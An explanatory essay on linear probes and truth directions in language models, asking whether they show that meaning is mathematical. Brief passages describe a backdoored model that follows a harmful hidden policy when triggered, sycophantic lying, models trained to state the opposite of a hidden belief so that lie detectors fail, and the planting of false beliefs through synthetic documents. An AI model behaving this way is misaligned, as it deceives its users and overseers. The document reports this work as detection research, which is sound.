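# Do language models' internal representations of truth, sentiment and ethics show that meaning is mathematical?

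## What has been found inside language models, and what is it said to show?

A language model is a program that continues text, and as it runs it represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers. Researchers can often use simple arithmetic on these lists to read abstract properties of a text, such as whether it is true, how positive it is, or which moral concern it raises. They multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results to get a total that is, for example, high for true statements and low for false ones. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, found that one such sum mostly captures how positive or negative a text is, in several models and across a range of tasks. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* reports that other high-level semantic information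 can be separated in a similarly simple way, in 11 models and on six scientific topics.

Some writers take such findings as evidence that meaning is mathematical. Vartziotis (2026), in *Language as Mathematical Structure*, presents "meaning as mathematical discovery rather than social construction". In his theory, each word exerts a field over a space of meanings. The field is strongest at the word's own position and weakens with distance, and phrases get their sense from the way the fields interact. Vartziotis counts the success of language models as support, but he also calls mathematical structure and social use complementary, and lists extensive testing as future work. The claim that the two are complementary is much weaker than the claim that meaning is discovered rather than socially constructed, and judging which one the evidence could favour requires some knowledge of the experiments.

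### How a model turns text into numbers

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each one. Each vector has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts all of its numbers, including those in the vectors, towards values that would have made the prediction better. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, so "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "chair".

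The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually dozens of them. Within a layer, a step called attention moves information between positions in the text. This is how the vector for "bank" can come out differently depending on whether "river" or "loan" stands earlier in the sentence. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then reworks the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their results to what was already there. If h is the vector that enters the layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling:

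h′ = h + attention(h)

h(new) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. To study a whole sentence, researchers often take the hidden state at its last token, because information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so only the last token has access to the whole sentence. Each layer therefore represents the sentence as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

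Only after the last layer does the model make a prediction. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector of its own. The model multiplies this entry by entry with the final hidden state and adds up the products, which gives the token a score s. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(s for that token) / the sum of exp(s) over all tokens

Suppose the text so far is "He is the" and the vocabulary contains only two tokens, "king", with a score of 3, and "queen", with a score of 1. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) about 2.7, "king" gets a probability of 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7), or 88%. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

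Language models are trained only to predict the next token. No one tells them to set aside a number for truth or positive sentiment, so people were surprised by how accessible such properties were in the hidden states.

### A worked example in two dimensions

In a hypothetical model whose hidden states have two numbers each, two true statements might lie at (2, 1) and (3, 3), and two false ones at (−2, 1) and (−1, 3). The true statements average (2.5, 2) and the false ones (−1.5, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 0). This difference of means is a direction, which defines a line through the space along which every hidden state has a position.

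The score of a hidden state is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of (4, 0). The true statements score 8 and 12, and the false ones score −8 and −4. The class averages are 10 and −6, so the threshold can be set halfway between them, at 2. A new statement at (1, 5) scores 4, so the rule classes it as true. Its second entry is larger than that of any other statement but doesn't affect the score, because the two classes had the same average second entry and the second weight is therefore zero.

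A rule of this kind is a linear probe. Researchers often use a fitting procedure, rather than the difference of means, to find the weights and threshold that work best on labelled examples. This may give a slightly different direction. For instance, the weights (4, 1) also separate the four statements. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions. It is 0.97 between (4, 0) and (4, 1), and 0 between (4, 0) and the vertical direction (0, 1).

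A linear probe needs to be tested on examples that were not used to fit it, because it can fit a small enough set of examples whatever their labels. A straight line can split three points in a plane into two groups in any way, provided the three do not lie on one line. The same holds in higher dimensions. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a linear probe can typically fit 4,097 examples perfectly, even if their labels were assigned at random.

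A common measure for that test is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The four statements above give 1.0, because both true ones score higher than both false ones. Another true statement at (−1.5, 2) would score −6, above one false statement and below the other. Five of the six true-false pairs would then be in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still misclassify many statements if its threshold is in the wrong place.

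A probe only reads a model's hidden states, whereas steering changes them. Researchers add a direction to the hidden states while the model runs and look for a change in its output. Adding (4, 0) to the false statement at (−2, 1) moves it to (2, 1), the position of a true statement, and moves the false statement at (−1, 3) to the position of the other true one. All later layers then work with the shifted vector. The test is whether the model behaves differently, for example by answering "true" where it had answered "false". A higher probe score is not evidence that it does. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a direction to any hidden state raises its score along that direction by the square of the direction's length. The increase is 16 in the example, and it would be 16 even if the model made no use of the first number.

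Ablation removes the part of a hidden state that lies along a direction. For a direction v the formula is

h(ablated) = h − (h·v / v·v) v

where the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding. With v = (4, 0) this sets the first number to zero. The true statement at (2, 1) and the false one at (−2, 1) both end up at (0, 1), and the other two both end up at (0, 3). No probe of any kind could now tell true from false at this layer. If the model gets worse at some task as a result, it was presumably relying on the missing part. Real hidden states are less obliging, since other directions may carry traces of the same information, and some researchers therefore fit a fresh probe after each removal, delete its direction too, and repeat.

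### Three discoveries with one name

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent many concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The phrase does not mean the same thing in all of them. In a short talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) pointed out that the literature contained at least three different discoveries, with no obvious reason for them to be related.

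The oldest finding is that, in some models, the step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" is roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", as if the same direction stood for the change of gender. How well this works depends heavily on the test. Lee and colleagues cite a set of word vectors called GloVe, which solved 75% of such analogies on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one. Truth fits this pattern badly because, as Nguyen and Leng (2025) note in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, truthfulness corresponds to no particular pair of tokens. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" makes a true sentence about the capital of France false, but can make a false sentence about the capital of Italy true.

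A separate finding is that linear probes can read features from a model's hidden states. Probing needs labelled examples but no word pairs, so it can cover truth, sentiment or anything else people can label. Steerability is another separate finding, in which adding a particular vector to the hidden states changes one feature of the output. In a well-known case, strengthening a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet made the model write more about the bridge, which has no opposite to complete a word pair.

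Veitch went on to argue that the three reduce to one if angles are measured in a suitable way. Lee and colleagues object that the proof covers only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. A strong version is that models represent all the features they use as directions, and a weak version is that they represent some of them this way. Lee and colleagues complain that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since its defenders can say that any counterexample is not one of the "some". They want researchers to specify the model, layer, property and test data for each claim, and whether they are claiming that the information is present or that it is used.

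### What each experiment can establish

A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of one model's activations at one layer can recover the property on data like those tested. Even this result needs careful interpretation, because the probe may have learned to compute the property itself instead of extracting what the model already represented.

This worry predates current models. In 2019, researchers usually probed for grammar, often in ELMo, an earlier kind of language model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a "control task", which gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The grammar of a sentence doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed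 only by memorising each word's label.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real grammar and 71.2% on the nonsense task. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between a probe's two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. If a probe can learn almost anything, its success is weak evidence about the hidden states. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer beat its second on real grammar, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 points to 26.0.

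Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need a baseline but objected to this one. The control task gives "love" the same label every time, though in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy is therefore to memorise the labels, which makes the task quite unlike language. Researchers still use controls, but now tailor them to the case. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how far along a state is. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat it by an average of 0.284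 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, a solid margin given that guessing scores 0.5.

Control tasks help to show that the information comes from the hidden states and not from the probe, but they cannot show that the model uses it. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example the second number reflected the length of the sentence, and that no later layer used it. A probe for length would score perfectly, yet deleting the number would not change the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes this as a standing problem with probes, because a hidden state may contain leftovers from earlier processing that later steps never use. A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the property. Common words tend to belong to certain parts of speech, for example, so a probe for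 grammar could be detecting how common a word is.

In an experiment recounted by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and others showed how easily a detector can achieve a high score. They used a model with a planted fault: it behaved normally until a trigger appeared in its input, such as the year 2024, and then followed a harmful hidden policy. They built the detector from a difference of means, using prompts that did not need to contain the trigger or the harmful behaviour. One pair asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, with "yes" as the answer in one prompt and "no" in the other. The detector picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers' explanation was that the trigger moved the hidden states so far that the triggered and normal cases stayed apart along many different directions. If so, the high score is weak evidence that the detector's direction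 represents danger, though this hardly affects its use as a safety filter.

Failed probes call for the same caution. Lee and colleagues describe work on a model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes for whether a square held a white or a black piece were only 62 to 75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The model had represented the information in terms the first probes were not set up to read.

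Showing that a model uses a representation requires intervening on it. If ablation makes the model worse at a task, that is good evidence that the removed part contributed, as long as the removal did not damage something else. If nothing changes, the result is less informative, because the model may hold the same information in several places. Steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but not that the direction is the model's whole representation or that the model normally produces its output that way. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request, but Barez and colleagues point out that the model may also represent refusal in undiscovered ways. The case for a direction is strongest when a probe can read it, steering along it has the expected effect and ablating it makes the model worse at the task. Tigges and colleagues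 intervened on a sentiment direction and found that it affected the model's output on both toy tasks and real film reviews.

### Three claims about meaning

These results are all about models. Judging whether they show that "meaning is mathematical" requires deciding what that phrase means, and people use it to make at least three claims.

The modelling claim is that mathematics can describe and predict facts about meaning. A probe that sorts unseen statements into true and false better than chance is already evidence for this claim.

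The structural claim is that meaning consists in relations among expressions or representations, and that mathematics can state those relations in full. Bradley, Gastaldi and Terilla lean toward this claim in *The Structure of Meaning in Language* (2024). They write that "meaning can emerge from pure form" and call for a return to structuralism, the school of linguistics that explains each element of a language by its relations to the others.

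The identity claim is that meanings are mathematical objects, so the meaning of a sentence might be a vector, not just something a vector represents.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others. For example, equations predict the tides very closely, but this doesn't show that the sea consists of relations or that a tide is a function.

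## Is there a direction for truth inside language models?

Truth is a harder case for the linear representation hypothesis than sentiment. Words such as "wonderful" indicate a positive review, but no particular word marks a statement as true. A direction that separated true statements from false ones regardless of topic or grammar would have to capture something quite abstract. Researchers have been looking for one since at least 2022.

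### Early probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier to judge from a model's hidden states whether a statement was true. Their 6,084 statements covered six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained the classifier on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about one subject. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30B. Their classifiers were 69 to 83% accurate on subjects that did not overlap with the training data. But both teams' classifiers were small neural networks, so these results did not show that truth was a direction.

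Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to find truth without any labels, since people cannot label statements whose truth they don't know. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on logic instead. It takes a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two texts must be true and the other false. CCS takes the hidden state of each text and subtracts the average for all texts with the same answer, so that the probe can't simply detect which word the text ends with. A linear probe then turns each hidden state into a probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

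loss = (p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first term of the loss is the consistency condition, which requires the probabilities of a statement and its opposite to add up to 1. A probe could meet it by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the two probabilities is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. The loss is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5, and almost 0 if they are 0.99 and 0.01.

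Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, to make the models more likely to answer wrongly. This didn't work on most models, but it lowered the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model's hidden states evidently still contained information about the right answers when its output was wrong.

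Levinstein and Herrmann then inserted "not" into the statements. Classifiers that were 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts were 37 to 41% accurate on negated versions of those facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53 and 60%. The classifiers had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

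CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to plain sentences and their negations. Its loss was very low, but its accuracy was 50 to 57%. (The minimum is 50%, because the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true" and researchers pick the more accurate reading.) About half of the sentences in each group were true, but at the last layer the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, because it had learned to detect "not". Any property that one member of each pair has and the other lacks can satisfy both of CCS's conditions, and subtracting the group averages had not removed this one. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that the most prominent difference left after the subtraction need not be knowledge.

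### Truth or just plausible text?

Language models learn to predict text, so a probe for truth might instead be detecting how probable a text is. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a study designed partly to rule this out. The researchers took simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and ran them through versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

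They first examined the hidden states with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most without using the labels. Along the top two directions, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups in the two larger models. The groups did not always line up across types of statement, though. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated along the same direction for both.

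In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. The two topics have little in common except that statements about them can be true or false, so this is some of the best evidence for a shared direction.

The probes might still be detecting probable text rather than truth. For the Spanish translations, truth and the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave the text had a correlation of 0.95. Negation reverses the relationship, and for negated translations the correlation was −0.89. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the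 affirmative translations but worse than chance on datasets where probable text tended to be false. The truth probes must therefore have picked up something beyond probability. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed in a toy model that distinguishing true statements from false ones helps prediction if true statements tend to occur near other true ones, which may be why a text predictor would need the distinction.

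Finally, Marks and Tegmark tested the effect of intervening on the model. They gave it a prompt that presented a Spanish translation and asked for the label TRUE or FALSE, and added a truth direction to the hidden states at the end of the statement. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for a false statement that the model labels TRUE as confidently as it labels a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction taken from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making the model label false statements TRUE and 0.97 for the reverse. A direction from logistic regression, a standard fitting procedure, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. Marks and Tegmark attribute the gap to how logistic regression handles other features that overlap with truth, which is to tilt the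 direction away from them. The tilted direction can classify statements well even if it isn't the one along which the model represents truth.

The difference of means from the control text classified truth poorly but still scored 0.70 and 0.54 as an intervention. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability are so closely correlated in the Spanish data. If so, the steering experiment is weaker evidence than the transfer experiment for a direction specific to truth.

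### A second direction for polarity

Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements worked better, but could not say why. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained it with two directions. The general truth direction, t(G), points from false to true in every sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction, t(P), points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. They modelled each hidden state as

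h ≈ m + τ t(G) + τ p t(P)

where m is the average for that set of statements, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They then chose the two directions that made the errors of this approximation as small as possible.

Suppose t(G) is (1, 0), t(P) is (0, 2) and m is zero. The two directions always occur together in affirmative sentences, so a probe trained only on those sentences finds the sum of the directions, (1, 2). The probe gives the following scores.

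| Statement | Hidden state | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 2) | 1 | 5 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −2) | −1 | −5 |
| Negated, true | (1, −2) | 1 | −3 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | −1 | 3 |

The probe (1, 2) sorts affirmative statements perfectly and gets every negated one backwards. This happens because t(P) is longer than t(G) here. In general, the gap between negated truths and negated falsehoods along the sum is proportional to

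(t(G) + t(P)) · (t(G) − t(P)) = |t(G)|² − |t(P)|²

If t(P) is longer than t(G), the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If the lengths are equal, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and if t(G) is longer, it classifies them correctly.

Bürger and colleagues tested their directions on topics left out of training. In Llama 3 8B, the general direction, t(G), classified affirmative and negated statements accurately, while t(P) misclassified nearly all the negated ones. t(G) also worked for sentences joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data. The team found the same structure in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B. A lie detector built on the two directions was 94% accurate on simple statements, and the conference slides for *Truth is Universal* report 93.8% accuracy on a more realistic set of 52 scenarios in which a model lied.

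All of the main analysis came from layer 12 of a 32-layer model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed every layer of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B and found that the balance between the two directions changes with depth. At layer 7, t(P) accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t(G) for about 10%. From layer 4 to layer 10, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. At layer 12, each direction accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers, t(G) accounted for more of the variation than t(P), and the affirmative probes began to work on negated statements.

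The formula predicts this order. Marks and Tegmark had seen something similar in LLaMA 2 13B, where statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not how models represent truth in general. That seems right, and it makes the negation failures look much less damaging, because a probe can fail on "not" when it is applied to too early a layer.

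### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Most of this work used plain facts. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range in February 2026, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. They assembled five types of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
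- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, from an existing dataset of everyday moral judgements.

The first four sets contained about 1,200 statements each, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated and the researchers filtered by hand. The ethical set had 4,000 examples in a different format. A user's message described an action, and the assistant replied either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". "This is wrong" is a correct verdict on a cruel act, so the ethical probe had to separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones, by the dataset's standards, rather than good actions from bad ones.

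Ying and colleagues then added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then repeated the questions with an invented biography of a user who had impressive credentials and endorsed a particular answer. When the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. As a control for each lie, they used the same question and biography but had the user endorse the model's original answer.

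For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because the user then expects falsehoods, the researchers counted true statements as lies. This definition is debatable, but it separates literal truth from meeting the user's expectations.

A probe trained on any one of the five types of truth transferred well to the other four, but its AUROC on both kinds of lie was about 0.55, barely above guessing. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types, so reversing its answers would have given 0.72. It had apparently learned a good deal about literal truth, but with the labels reversed, as they were in its training data.

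The multiple-choice format might explain some of the trouble with sycophancy, since "I believe the best answer is (D)" is an unusual sort of factual statement. It can't explain all of it, because the trouble was smaller in the base model, which has been trained on text but not yet trained to be an assistant. When Ying and colleagues compared the two models, probes trained on the four types other than ethical truth reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. The later training seems to have moved sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods, which Ying and colleagues suggest may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In the Qwen models, though, the shift appeared only with a stronger constraint on the size of the probe's weights.

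A single probe trained on all the domains together performed well on every one, about as well as the best individual probes. This fits earlier work by Liu, Chen and colleagues, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. According to Ying and colleagues, probes in that study lost about 25% of their accuracy on unfamiliar data when trained on one dataset, but transferred robustly when trained on more than 40. Poor transfer from facts to sycophancy therefore doesn't rule out a direction that covers both.

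Ying and colleagues warn that such a probe might miss a kind of lie absent from its training data. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. But both detectors that used hidden states did much worse on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and state its opposite.

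### When do two directions agree?

Earlier researchers had often compared truth directions by cosine similarity and taken low values as evidence that models represent several unrelated kinds of truth. Ying and colleagues argue that the measure is misleading here. Their hidden states have 8,192 numbers, but nearly all the variation lies along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ wildly in the thousands of remaining directions without classifying a single statement differently. They therefore used a Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

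cos(A, B) = w(A)ᵀ Σ w(B) / (√(w(A)ᵀ Σ w(A)) × √(w(B)ᵀ Σ w(B)))

Here w(A) and w(B) are the probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, a table of how much each number in the hidden state varies and how the numbers vary together.

For example, the probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But if the first coordinate of the test data has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis version is (100 − 0.25)/(100 + 0.25), or about 0.995. The probes differ only in the sign of their weight on the second coordinate, which hardly varies, so they rank statements in nearly the same order.

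Across pairs of datasets, this measure predicted with an R² of 0.98 how well a probe trained on one dataset would work on the other, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. R² is the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for. Probes trained on definitional truth reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth, even though the ordinary cosine between most pairs of probes was close to zero.

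The close fit may have a simple explanation. The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the scores that two probes give to the same test statements. One of the probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so a probe that agrees with it will also be accurate. The result does undermine the argument from small angles, but it doesn't show that the model has a single direction for truth, because a high correlation between two probes' scores can come from several shared directions.

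### Erasing and steering

Ying and colleagues looked for directions that varied in how general they were by repeatedly fitting a probe to all the domains and removing the direction it found. The first direction was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and the next few also worked across domains. After removing these shared directions, they could still find others that were accurate in one domain and close to chance elsewhere.

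The researchers also found directions that were shared by some domains but not all. They erased everything a linear probe could use to detect one type of truth, then retrained probes on the rest. The new probes were still nearly perfect on their own types, but they transferred to some domains and failed completely on others. In a mathematical model of this pattern, directions shared by three to six domains accounted for most of the structure, and fully general or fully specific directions accounted for less.

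Ying and colleagues tested steering on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Most domain-specific directions raised this ratio, and on average they raised it by about 5%, but the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These small changes mostly affected questions on which the model already favoured the right answer.

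The difference may be partly because all the questions were factual, while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. General directions can still affect what a model does. Marks and Tegmark's direction transferred from cities to Spanish words and had large effects, but their model was labelling statements as true or false, which uses the information more directly than answering a question does.

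### Harder statements and smaller models

Even for literal truth, a probe's success depends on how much work it takes to check the statement. Poulis and colleagues built tasks that ranged from single facts to counting ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five) and from one arithmetic operation to three. True and false statements of simple facts became separable in the early to middle layers, while those that required arithmetic or real counting became separable much later. A probe trained on a two-city version of the counting task, which a model can solve by checking each city, reached only 0.57 on the five-city version. A probe trained on the five-city version reached 0.82, so the model's representations contained some linear information that the simpler task's direction didn't capture.

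For two- and three-step arithmetic, true and false statements overlapped heavily even along the direction that best separated them. The overlap may reflect the models' arithmetic ability more than their representation of truth, since the study did not check whether the models could answer correctly.

Instructions also affected the probes. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the probes trained on one format were almost at right angles to those trained on the other. This angle was measured with the ordinary cosine, which Ying and colleagues showed can mislead, but probes also performed much worse at some layers when moved from one format to the other. The instruction sometimes made the representation of truth more uniform across different kinds of statement. At layer 25, probes trained on two-step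 arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts without an instruction, but scored 0.96 with one.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, July 2026) measured how much of the truth signal lies along a single direction in 14 models, most with 3 billion parameters or fewer. The study used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and took the direction along which the differences between their hidden states were largest. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of well-known facts, close to the 0.989 of a full linear probe. On a mixture of two harder datasets, it scored 0.638 against the probe's 0.841, so the single direction missed much of the information available to the probe.

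Much of the study is about how easily such measurements can mislead. It took the hidden state from the full stop at the end of each sentence. Removing the full stop made the answer word the last token and shrank the average gap between the single direction and the full probe from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth then looked one-dimensional in every model, but Vicidomini attributes this to the identity of the answer word.

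Polarity had a clear effect in the same small model. At layer 14 of 28, the direction for affirmative statements scored 0.981 on affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on the negated facts.

Vicidomini proposes that the truth signal is closer to one-dimensional in models with more factual knowledge, and reports that the gap from one-dimensional shrinks with knowledge within each family of models. The study's table supports this only in part. Llama 3.2 3B scored higher on the test facts than the 1B version (42% against 36%) and had a smaller gap. The larger of two Granite models also scored higher than the smaller one (34% against 26%), but its gap was slightly larger. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B scored slightly lower than the base version, yet its gap was much smaller (0.007 against 0.098). Something other than knowledge must be affecting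 the gap.

The result about kinds of fact is firmer. Vicidomini fitted separate truth directions for 33 relations, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, and measured the angles between them in each model. The pattern of angles was similar across models. All 91 pairs agreed to some degree, with an average correlation of 0.80 after correcting for measurement noise. Even plain factual truth therefore has structure that a single direction leaves out.

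### One direction, several or a range?

A probe can work in every domain without corresponding to anything general in the model. Suppose that truths about geography lie at (1, 0) and falsehoods at (−1, 0), while truths about sycophantic answers lie at (0, 1) and falsehoods at (0, −1). The two directions are at right angles, so a probe for one is useless for the other. But the direction (1, 1) gives every truth a score of 1 and every falsehood a score of −1. Someone who trained a probe on both domains would find this direction and could mistake it for a universal truth direction, although it is only the sum of two separate ones.

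Ying and colleagues suggest that something like this may explain why their general direction was good at detecting falsehoods but bad at steering. If so, the success of joint training shows that a single weighted sum can sort the cases, but leaves open whether the model itself ever uses that sum.

The toy example can't explain every result, though. A probe trained on comparisons of numbers was over 95% accurate on Spanish translations, and probes transferred between five types of truth as different as definitions and fiction. If the directions were fully separate, the first probe would have done no better than chance and the others wouldn't have transferred. Models do share something across these domains, at least for simple statements in the layers where polarity no longer dominates.

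The evidence therefore best supports a range of truth directions. Some distinguish true from false for many kinds of statement, some for a few and some for only one, and their relative strength changes with the layer, the prompt and the model's training. "The truth direction" is convenient shorthand for one of them within a particular experiment. These findings support the modelling claim, since simple mathematics can be used to predict a good deal about which statements a model will treat alike. But they make it hard to identify truth with a particular vector, because one would have to specify which vector, at which layer and after which prompt. All of these probes were also trained on labels or logical conditions that other properties, such as being widely believed, might satisfy just as well.

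## Does the direction track truth itself?

A probe can sort true statements from false ones without detecting truth. "Paris is in France" is true, but models also rely on it in their answers, readers expect other sentences to agree with it, and the training data contain many sentences like it. A probe that detected any of these other properties would classify the statement correctly. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) adds narrower properties that a probe might detect, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and believed by most Westerners. More careful labelling would not remove the problem, because researchers need test statements whose truth is well settled, and those tend to be easy to verify and widely believed.

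To tell the candidates apart, researchers need cases where they differ. Marks and Tegmark used datasets where probable text tended to be false, and Ying and colleagues used a prompt that led the user to expect falsehoods. Other experiments have varied what a model has learned, the text around a statement, the statement's wording, and whether the statement is about anything real.

### Teaching a model something false

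The most direct way to separate truth from what a model treats as true is to teach it a falsehood. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false claims, mostly adding them one at a time to Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, another language model wrote articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as established. The researchers then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model applied this claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it kept to the claim when challenged. They also checked whether its hidden states for the claim resembled those for true statements.

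Plausible falsehoods often passed all three tests. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were more fragile, and their hidden states still differed from those for genuine knowledge. Putting a falsehood in a persuasive prompt, without any training, often changed the model's behavior, but the hidden states still differed from those for true statements.

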